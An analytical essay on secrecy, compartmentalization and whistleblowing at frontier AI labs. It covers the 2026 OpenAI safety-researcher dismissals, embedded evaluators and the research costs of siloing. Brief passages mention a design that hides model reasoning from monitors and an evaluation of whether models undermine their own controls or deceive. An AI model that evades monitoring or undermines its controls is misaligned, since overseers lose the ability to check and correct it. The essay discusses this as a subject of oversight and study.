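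A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which an employee promises to keep certain information secret, usually even after leaving. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk of the law firm Fenwick advise AI companies to define that information clearly. A vague definition such as "all information about our models" would cover both a training recipe and a failed safety test, although the public has a much stronger interest in hearing about the test.

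Some companies have also asked departing staff to sign nondisparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized, and the company released most former employees from the promise. Such agreements do little to protect secrets, because a person can criticize a company without revealing how it trains its models.

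Counihan and colleagues want departing employees to give a sworn statement that they have kept nothing, in addition to the usual device recovery and log checks. The researchers would start monitoring more closely before that, when a valuable employee is selling equity or interviewing elsewhere. A signed statement is weak protection by itself, as Google found with Linwei Ding. It is mainly useful later in court, where a false statement helps show that the person acted deliberately.

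They also advise companies that hire from competitors to have new employees confirm that they aren't bringing confidential material. This protects the new employer from a lawsuit and gives the old employer some protection for its secrets that it couldn't have arranged itself.

### Why restrictions matter in court

A company can sue a former employee who takes its secrets, as xAI did, but only if the information legally counts as a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. California's statute has a similar test.

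Internal restrictions therefore have a legal purpose as well as a practical one. If a lab pastes its training recipe into a channel that all 3,000 employees can read, a defendant can argue that the lab never treated it as a secret. Nondisclosure agreements, labels, access lists and records of staff training help rebut that argument. The measures only have to be reasonable, so a successful theft doesn't prove they were inadequate, and a company doesn't need anything like ISL5 to win.

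This may push companies toward measures that are easy to document. A lawyer can show a jury a signed agreement that names the codeword ALPINE, but can't easily show that researchers were careful about what they said at lunch. The law also gives companies a reason to enforce their rules consistently, because a defendant can argue that the company didn't really object to a practice its managers had tolerated for years. A lab that tightens its rules therefore has good reason to act on violations quickly, but should first tell staff that the rules have changed.

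A rival can discover even a well-protected trade secret independently or work it out from a product bought legally. Publication also ends the secrecy. Once The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, OpenAI could try to find and punish the source, but it couldn't make that fact secret again.

Labs can't easily sue former employees for using ideas they remember. California won't enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court may not bar someone from a new job merely because of what she knows. It needs evidence that she is likely to misuse that knowledge.

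### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Little is publicly known about what OpenAI thought Izmailov had leaked, and most of what is known about Aschenbrenner's case comes from Aschenbrenner himself.

Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached human-level AI. He said he had removed what he considered sensitive and then sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as normal practice at the company at the time. He also said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

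He also connected the dismissal to the security memo he had sent to board members after the breach of OpenAI's forum. He said that human resources had formally warned him for sending it, and that when OpenAI fired him, he learned that the memo was why he was not just warned again. OpenAI denied the connection.

If Aschenbrenner's account of the document is right, the dispute was partly about who decides what is safe to share. He checked the document himself and saw nothing sensitive, but his employer considered one sentence about its planning sensitive. Authors are poorly placed to judge this alone because they may not know what other information an outsider could combine with what they wrote. A rule requiring a second reader would have settled the matter before he sent anything.

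### Wang, Korbak and Balesni

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three more people. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it.

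OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It described a pattern of misconduct but gave no examples. It also argued that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

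The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on October 8 with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied misconduct and defended each researcher's work in turn. Each also gave a reason for the dismissal in separate posts and comments.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's defense |
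|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring of models' written reasoning; contact for METR | How he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this orally, not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies |
| Wang | Co-led a program that builds structured arguments for a model's safety | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |
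| Balesni | Tests of models' alignment; commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Wang describes an ordinary failure of access management. She no longer needed to read the executive's email, but IT did not act on her request to remove her access, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. If that is all that happened, an access review should have caught the problem, and dismissing her would discourage others from reporting their own mistakes. OpenAI has not published its version, which may include other conduct.

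Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays a later Wall Street Journal report on the investigation. After The Information's September article about Astra, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team called them into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company reportedly found that they had set messages to disappear.

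Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. They also destroy evidence that might have cleared the three researchers. Without the messages, neither the company nor the researchers can show whether the chats contained a secret.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say they were not The Information's source and don't know who was. They point out that the article harmed their efforts to get several companies to limit designs that are harder to monitor. That is a plausible reason not to leak, because publicity about a more efficient design encourages other labs to copy it. But the letter doesn't settle what any of them told Greenblatt, who is not a journalist.

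Their broader complaint was that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made the colleagues they left behind "afraid to speak and operate" as they had until the previous week. They also feared that the company would use the case to justify ending its work with METR or restricting METR's access. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

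### OpenAI's reply and the letter from Congress

OpenAI responded on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the three researchers had done.

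Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, describes an internal memo in which an OpenAI research leader praised the three for their work, agreed with the recommendations in their letter, and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. A spokesperson said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had violated, OpenAI did not answer directly.

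Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13. By calling the three "apparent whistleblowers", the lawmakers assumed part of what the two sides dispute.

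The most important facts are still not public. OpenAI has not identified the information, the recipients or the written rules it says the researchers broke. It is unclear whether those rules existed at the time of the conversations, and whether the executives who supported Balesni's work knew exactly what he was sharing. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumor that one of them had shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

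Much of both accounts could be true. A researcher doing assigned safety work in good faith can still send something that a clear policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against employees who have become inconvenient. Choosing between these explanations would require the messages, the policies in force that summer, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things.

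The fear among colleagues is also hard to measure. The main public evidence is the letter, whose signatories had just lost their jobs, and people who decide to keep quiet leave no record. Earlier posts give some indication of how open the company had been. All three had posted publicly about AI risk in September. Korbak wrote that month that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

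OpenAI also has a practical reason not to frighten its researchers. The best of them are scarce, well paid, and able to find work elsewhere easily. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how they have used that position to influence company policy. If strict enforcement drives some of them to rivals, they will take what they know with them.

### What safety staff need to see

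Need-to-know works well for Dr. Chen because she can usually rely on the training team's summary of how the recipe responds to different data. The team wants the same thing she does and has no reason to mislead her. A safety researcher, however, is often checking the work of the people who write the summary, and needs to find what they have missed or played down. She may not know what to ask for until she has looked around.

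Astra's design, for example, makes some of the model's reasoning less visible to humans, according to press reports. A researcher who monitors that reasoning has to know about the design, or she might think she is reading all of the reasoning when she is reading only part of it. The design was also among OpenAI's most sensitive secrets at the time.

Safety staff with this kind of access are integrators, and they add to the risk of a leak. In the earlier example with 20 compartments and 25 integrators, the chance of losing the whole recipe within a year was 12 percent. Giving 15 safety researchers the same access would raise it to 18 percent at the same leak rate. That increase is significant, but a lab could offset it by revoking full access for 15 people who have it mostly out of habit, such as administrators.

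Talking to outsiders creates a different problem. Balesni was working on commitments between companies not to build models that nobody can monitor. Companies can't agree to avoid a type of design without describing it, and the description may reveal what one of them is already doing. An investigation like METR's also depends on quick, informal conversation, because outsiders don't know the company's systems and would otherwise spend weeks on questions an employee can answer in a minute.

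Security specialists reply, with good reason, that a leak does the same damage whether the leaker wanted money or safer AI. Safety researchers see a lot of sensitive material and have many outside contacts, which makes them attractive targets for spies posing as fellow researchers. Even an honest contact may keep the material on a poorly protected phone. And if every employee may decide which secrets the public interest requires her to share, the lab can't count on keeping any secret.

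Leaks can also harm safety, as Anthropic argued in its 2023 policy and as experts feared in Astra's case. People concerned about safety don't always want more openness. Aschenbrenner, for example, had wanted OpenAI to guard its methods more strictly.

This reply is convincing against unregulated sharing, but it doesn't show that safety staff should have less access or fewer outside contacts. It supports giving them approved ways to get information and talk to outsiders. A lab could name the employees who may talk to each outside group, list the subjects they may discuss, and provide a managed channel that keeps records. A second person cleared for the material could check documents before they go out. This reviewer should have to answer within a day or so, because a slow approval during an investigation can have the same effect as a refusal.

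With the record, an employee who followed the procedure could prove it, and the company could say exactly how someone had bypassed it without revealing the secret.

### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

A lab also needs a way for employees to report a danger when their managers are part of the problem. According to the letter from Congress, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The executives could act on the warning, but they were also responsible for the schedule. A reporting channel should therefore lead to someone who is not responsible for release schedules.

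California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the most specific U.S. law on this. It protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees, or bind them by contract to keep silent, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the act. Catastrophic risks include incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

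Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

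SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators or journalists. The Defend Trade Secrets Act has a separate exception that lets anyone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company that leaves this exception out of its confidentiality agreements can't collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee.

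| Recipient of a safety researcher's report | Protected by SB 53 | Covered by the federal trade-secret exception |
|---|---|---|
| Her superiors, or a colleague who can fix the problem | Yes | Not needed, since the secret stays in the company |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| A federal authority | Yes | Yes |
| Her own lawyer | No | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No | No |
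| A journalist | No | No |

A "yes" in the table is conditional under both laws. The federal exception requires a suspected violation of law, and many risky decisions about AI are legal. SB 53's special protection does not cover employees outside the safety teams, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or a superior.

In the 2026 dispute, all three researchers had jobs that SB 53 might well cover, but the law doesn't list conversations with outside evaluators such as METR or Greenblatt among protected reports. Any legal protection would probably have to come from something else they did, such as raising a concern with a superior. Neither side has said publicly whether the researchers made such a report.

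The European Union's Whistleblower Directive goes somewhat further. It has covered violations of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026, and in some cases it protects people who go public. They generally have to report to the authorities first and wait for a response, unless the public is in imminent danger. The directive covers only breaches of listed EU laws, so it wouldn't protect someone who disclosed a lawful but alarming design.

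### Evaluators inside the labs

Bringing evaluators into the company avoids part of this problem. An employee who talks to an approved evaluator on the premises isn't leaking anything, and the company can check what information leaves the building. Outsiders also depend less on what a few sympathetic employees choose to tell them.

The employee-like access that Anthropic announced for METR in October 2026 covers six people. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

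OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes separate agreements, each with its own scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

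Two of the four have published details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
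|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| What they may see | Employee-like access | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within set limits | Internal alignment tests run after training |
| Publication | METR's own reports, with no veto for Anthropic | Public reports | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Company's control over text | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |
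| What they may say about limits | That Anthropic removed something, and whether findings depend on it | The conditions and limitations of the work | Conditions described in the announcement |

On September 12, Altman had committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, the voluntary accord AI companies had signed at the White House. He hopes the program will lead to something broader.

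The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or severely limit it. OpenAI has not ended the work, since METR is among the four organizations. The work does have limits, but OpenAI may have planned them before the dismissals, and first trials are often narrow.

When a company redacts a passage from a report, the evaluator has already seen it and can take it into account. If a problem lies outside the agreed scope, however, the evaluator never sees it, and the report may look reassuring only because nobody looked there. The right to describe the limits of the work, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency", is valuable because it lets an evaluator who found no problem in the tests it could examine tell readers which tests it could not.

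The added risk to secrecy is modest. In the same example, letting six evaluators see a lab's entire recipe would raise the chance of losing it within a year from 12 percent to about 14 percent. Nothing suggests that they can see that much at either company, so the real increase is probably smaller.

METR poses an unusual problem because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who saw training methods at both could unintentionally reveal one company's ideas to the other, perhaps just by asking a well-informed question. Cooling-off periods reduce this risk when evaluators change jobs, but not when they visit both companies in the same month. METR could compartmentalize its own work by assigning a separate team to each company and keeping the teams' notes apart.

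## What siloing costs research

A lab that divides its own researchers routinely keeps them from warning each other about mistakes they share. METR would have the same problem if it assigned separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither team could warn the other about a testing mistake that both were making. No lab has published figures on how much research time it loses this way. The evidence consists of staff accounts, expert judgment and the history of two Google laboratories that worked apart for nine years.

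### How separation slows work

Teams that can't see each other's results repeat each other's work. Suppose a lab's data team finds that training on short documents first cuts compute by 40 percent. Six months later, a reinforcement learning team that isn't cleared to see that result has the same idea and uses a few hundred chips for three weeks to rediscover the result.

Failures are even easier to repeat. A failed technique is recorded only in the experiment tracker, while a successful one goes into the next model, where other teams may notice its effects. If only the data team can open that tracker, other teams will keep trying to put long documents first, because that sounds as plausible as putting them last.

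Methods that two teams develop separately can also interfere with each other. If each team finds a way to cut training costs by 20 percent, the two methods together should cut them by 36 percent (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), but the saving may be only 22 percent if both correct the same weakness. If one method sorts documents by length while the other needs mixed lengths in every batch, the run may fail. Neither team can test the combination, so the lab discovers the problem only when an integrator combines the methods, possibly in a very expensive run.

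Siloing also delays research. In the ISL5 scenario that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, Dr. Chen's question has to pass through four stages. If each stage takes two working days, she gets her answer after eight. Research questions tend to lead to more questions, and two follow-ups would bring the total to 24 working days, or nearly five weeks, so she may well decide to guess instead of asking.

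A closed project also has fewer people checking it. Suppose a bug drops the last sentence of every training document, and each engineer who works with the code has a 2 percent chance of noticing it. At least one of 300 engineers would almost certainly notice, but with 30 engineers the chance falls to 45 percent.

Finally, people dislike being left out. Tenting frustrated some teams at OpenAI, City AM reported, and a senior researcher who isn't cleared for her company's main project has a reason to consider other jobs. Unhappy researchers may also work more slowly. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late in the summer of 2026, some people at the company partly blamed low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google was also facing staff protests and had lost several top researchers, so secrecy was not the obvious cause.

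### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google bought the London startup DeepMind in 2014. As The Verge explained in a 2023 podcast, Google ran DeepMind as a separate company inside its parent, Alphabet, while also running its own AI team, Google Brain.

Google Brain and DeepMind ended up building the same kinds of model. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said on the podcast Latent Space that Brain and other parts of Google Research were working on language models and, separately, on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. He said DeepMind had its own projects, including the language model Chinchilla and the multimodal model Flamingo.

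All of these projects needed chips. According to the interviewer, Shawn Wang, a former OpenAI executive who later worked at Google thought that OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project, whereas everyone at Google had a quota of computing power. Dean somewhat agreed. If a company divides 10,000 chips equally among five model projects, its best model gets 2,000.

Brain and DeepMind shared ideas more than they shared chips, but not well. Both published many of their results, so Brain's researchers could read DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, but so could every competitor. People also moved between the labs. Oriol Vinyals joined Brain after his doctorate and later led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind. Even so, Dean said in a 2026 conversation (*Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk) that Google's best ideas were split among research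 teams that "weren't really collaborating". Large groups in London and California were also eight time zones apart.

It is less clear how much code they shared. Before the acquisition, Dean looked at DeepMind's code with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its researchers, and asked him not to show anything too sensitive. DeepMind then had about 55 or 60 people, and Kavukcuoglu had reviewed nearly all of its code, so he knew almost everything that was going on. A company that small hardly needs a system for sharing results, because one person can remember them.

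The labs had different managers, budgets and locations, and they were rivals. The Information headlined its story about their cooperation "Alphabet's Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI". Neither Dean nor Kavukcuoglu attributed the split to a secrecy policy.

Dean eventually wrote a memo arguing that it was foolish to divide the company's chips and best people this way. On April 20, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two labs into Google DeepMind. The merger was meant to "significantly accelerate" progress, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). Demis Hassabis, who became head of the combined lab, told staff in a memo that they needed to move faster, collaborate more closely and simplify decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

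### What participants say changed

The leaders of the merged lab mostly describe the merger as a success. In a February 2026 interview, Hassabis said one practical reason for it was that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). He had earlier told Big Technology that projects like Gemini, the lab's main family of models, had become enormous in staff and computing. In April 2026 he described people from across the company "pushing in one direction" and working more like a startup (The Next Web, 2026, *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*). Kavukcuoglu credited Gemini to the two labs' collaboration.

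These men planned or ran the merger, so they were unlikely to call it a mistake. Anonymous insiders were less positive. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* relays a report that the merger had not gone smoothly, tensions remained, and Hassabis himself disliked the new emphasis on commercial products.

Both versions may be accurate. Pooling the chips could have produced a better model even if many of the researchers resented their new colleagues.

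### Why the merger says little about secrecy

Brain and DeepMind were separate, competing organizations. Compartments hide particular methods on purpose, and each has an owner who can release a summary or admit someone, whereas a rival lab has no duty to answer a request. The Google case may therefore overstate the harm well-run compartments do to research. It could also understate that harm, since researchers like Vinyals could change labs freely, while moving under ISL5 would require a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period.

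Much of the benefit also came from pooling chips, and compartments don't divide a lab's chips. A company can train one model on one cluster while hiding parts of the recipe from most of its staff. When two equally equipped labs merge, they can put twice as much computing power into a single model. That doubling is worth about eight months of research at the rate methods improved between 2012 and 2023, even if the labs learn nothing from each other.

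Google changed many things besides the structure of its labs. It consolidated its model teams further in 2024 and unified its machine-learning infrastructure, partly for what Google's *Building for our AI future* calls "smarter compute allocation". Its cofounder Sergey Brin came back and worked on Gemini. The company was also buying chips on a huge scale, and Sifted cited a forecast that it would have five times OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2023 and 20 times as much a year later. ChatGPT had also frightened the company, which might have made its labs cooperate even if they had stayed separate.

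Google DeepMind's results have risen and fallen since then. Late in 2025, Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals and prompted an internal emergency at OpenAI, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). By August 2026, Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That month Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and Dean left. Google DeepMind was a single lab throughout, so the merger can't explain both the lead and the slump.

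Combining the labs may even have contributed to the slump. Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on the company's failure to prioritize coding. When a company has only one program, setting the wrong priorities puts the whole company behind. Two separate labs might have set different priorities, and one of them might have focused on coding.

Size can also slow a lab down. Calcalist reported that, according to four sources, bureaucracy had delayed Google's releases. The old division between London and California also persisted. Some leaders in London lost influence over Gemini after Kavukcuoglu moved to California, according to *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*.

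### "Everything or nothing" at OpenAI

OpenAI's tents are a more direct example of siloing, because the company deliberately restricted access to those projects. The evidence that they hurt research is limited, and nearly all of it comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, tenting had made it harder for teams to work together and had slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing".

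Under all-or-nothing access, a researcher who needs one number from a closed project must either do without it or join the project, which takes time and gives another person access to all of it. According to the same person, OpenAI later loosened the system. The company may have decided that the original arrangement was too inefficient, or it may have needed time to sort the material into smaller pieces.

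Rapid hiring may also explain the complaint about slower work. Engineer Calvin French-Owen recalled in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later. Gizmodo reported that by then he had been there longer than roughly 70 percent of the staff.

A company that triples in a year will have trouble coordinating whether or not it restricts information internally, because new employees don't know whom to ask. OpenAI tightened its secrecy while it was growing this quickly, so staff who remember easier collaboration may partly be remembering a smaller company.

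### Comparing labs

The available figures don't show people leaving secretive labs for open ones, as we would expect if secrecy made a lab a bad place to do research. Zeki Data, a British company, analyzed where AI engineers move, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining in the market for talent while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were struggling. OpenAI was gaining even though it used "tents" to restrict information about projects.

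Anthropic's success doesn't show whether openness or secrecy helps, because it has practiced both. It looks like the best example of an open lab, since its head of growth says that anyone there can read the researchers' notebook channels, but it also limits who knows about its compute multipliers, or did in 2023. Money probably explains more of the movement of staff between companies than either openness or secrecy does. DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for companies that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich when they did.

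In 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and gave the work on its most capable models to a small new group there, TBD Lab, while FAIR, an older research laboratory, continued alongside it. When Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division that October, it spared TBD Lab. This is evidence that the groups had unequal status, but not that Meta restricted access to research methods. People outside a favored group may become less willing to help it, which could slow research even if the group kept nothing secret.

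### Where RAND expects the burden to begin

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to burden researchers very little, ISL3 to impose noticeable constraints, and ISL4 and ISL5 to reshape how a lab operates. Defense contractors and companies in regulated industries already work under constraints similar to those at ISL3.

| Level | Expected burden | What a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|
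| ISL1 and ISL2 | Minimal | At ISL2, she has to ask for another team's results |
| ISL3 | Noticeable | She can't do research on her own laptop or copy files to a USB drive, and she signs an agreement for each compartment |
| ISL4 | Likely to reshape the lab | She can't use a coding assistant hosted elsewhere, works remotely only from approved places, and has to take vacations so that others can check her work |
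| ISL5 | Likely to reshape the lab further | She works only on site and in one compartment, needs approval for some travel, and may have to live at or near the site |

A frontier lab can reduce the effect of the rule on coding assistants by running its own model inside the compartment, but other rules are harder to work around. ISL5 limits access to people cleared under one country's system, such as cleared U.S. persons, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. At Google DeepMind, an American version of that rule would cut many researchers in London off from the methods behind Gemini, restoring much of the division the merger was meant to end.

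The ISL5 rules also allow no exceptions in an emergency. Suppose a training run on 10,000 chips crashes at night and the only engineer who can fix it needs three hours to reach the secure site. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the idle chips cost the lab $60,000 each time this happens.

Protecting model weights interferes less with research than restricting documents and conversations does, because it affects much less of the working day.

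RAND's experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption.

### People who combine insights

The rule that a person may belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments would hinder integrators most. An integrator is useful because she knows, for example, that the new data mix and the new network design both worsen the same training problem. She can't do that job if she is allowed to know about only one of them.

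Rotating people between compartments is a poor substitute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say how long the cooling-off period between compartments should last. If it were six months, a researcher learning three areas would spend a year waiting, and much of what she knew about the first would be out of date by the time she reached the third.

Exclusive compartments would also keep some ideas from getting started. At Google Brain, Vinyals worked on distillation, the technique that OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of using on its models. In the conversation that The Transcript Desk transcribed, he says another researcher, Geoffrey Hinton, had tried the idea on a set of images small enough for a laptop, and he wanted to test it at scale. By his account, Dean wrote much of the code with him and could double the project's computing power by changing a number on an internal website. They trained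 50 models on 300 million images, with different models specializing in things like cars or wild animals, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. That model was more accurate than any single model they could have trained on the images alone.

Only a few people did this work, so the project could easily have had a short access list. But it began when Vinyals heard about a small experiment of Hinton's. If Hinton's early results had been in a compartment that Vinyals couldn't enter, Vinyals would not have known to ask for them.

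### A break-even for 2,000 researchers

Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers and compartments take up 5 percent of their time, or two hours in a 40-hour week. The lab loses the equivalent of 100 researchers, and it would have to hire about 105 to replace them, because the new people would lose 5 percent of their time too. If each costs $1 million a year, the lab would spend $105 million a year, roughly what Amodei said a single secret of a few lines of code could be worth. The compartments would have to keep about one such secret from leaking each year to pay for themselves.

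A lab can't always make up for the lost time by spending more, because it can't always hire good researchers quickly. If it doesn't replace that time and its progress slows in proportion, it falls a little further behind each year.

| Time lost | Equivalent researchers | Progress lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 4 days |
| 5% | 100 | 18 days |
| 10% | 200 | 37 days |
| 20% | 400 | 73 days |

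The lab can compare this delay with the lead that secrecy protects. A method that cuts computing needs by 40 percent is equivalent to about six months of progress at the 2012 to 2023 rate of improvement. By the earlier estimate, reducing the number of people who know the method from 1,000 to 30 keeps it exclusive for about eight months longer if rivals would take a year to find it themselves, and less than seven weeks longer if they would take three months.

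A six-month advantage that lasts eight extra months adds about four months to the lab's average lead over a year. One that lasts only seven extra weeks adds about three weeks. If the lab finds one such method every year, the extra lead stays at that level, because each secret eventually gets out and a new one replaces it. But the lost research time accumulates. At 18 days a year, it exceeds three weeks after about 15 months and reaches four months after nearly seven years.

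Compartments that are worthwhile against slow rivals can therefore be a mistake against fast ones. The calculation probably overstates how much they slow research, because many labs are short of chips rather than researchers, and two lost hours matter less to someone who is waiting for a chip. It also treats rivals as independent, although a rival that relies on leaked methods would slow down along with the lab it copies.

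An average loss of 5 percent can also hide a bottleneck. If 50 integrators lose 40 percent of their time and the other 1,950 researchers lose about 4 percent, the total loss still equals the time of 100 researchers. But every large training run needs the integrators, so the whole lab may slow by much more than 5 percent.

Restricting fewer things is the easiest way to improve the balance between secrecy and research output. If only 300 of the 2,000 researchers work on material that needs a compartment and the rest work as before, a 5 percent loss of output among those 300 is equivalent to losing 15 people. The lab can still protect its few most valuable secrets.

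### Whether small teams gain focus

Some people think separation makes research faster. A team of 17 has 136 pairs of people who might need to talk, while a group of 200 has 19,900. When Alexandr Wang, who led Meta's new division, announced job cuts in October 2025, he similarly told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

French-Owen, who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in his essay that three or four different prototypes of it had been circulating inside the company before a team of about 17 people built and launched the product in seven weeks. The prototypes duplicated work, but they also let OpenAI choose among several attempts, so some duplication may be worthwhile.

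The Codex team was small but not sealed off. When it needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet its deadline, it asked their managers and got two engineers the next day. A closed project's team would first have had to admit the engineers and explain the rules, and their managers might not have known the project existed.

Google's leaders drew the opposite lesson about size. Noam Shazeer, then one of Gemini's leaders, said that one unified team was much better than five small, fragmented ones. He was talking about training a very large model, which takes many people and chips, whereas Codex was a product built on a model that OpenAI already had. Small groups may be best for exploring ideas or building tools but poorly suited to training frontier models.

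OpenAI's o1 model is the best evidence that a closed team can make a major advance. OpenAI developed it in a "tent", meaning that only approved staff had access to the project. More reviewers might have helped the team finish sooner, or their questions might have slowed it down. OpenAI ran the project only once, so there is no more open version to compare it with.

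## Judging whether compartmentalization works

OpenAI's decision to limit which employees knew about o1 was worth the lost research time only if it kept the method from rivals. Outsiders have little evidence of whether it did. They can count leaks reported in the press, but labs seldom mention the secrets they kept, and nobody can count unnoticed thefts.

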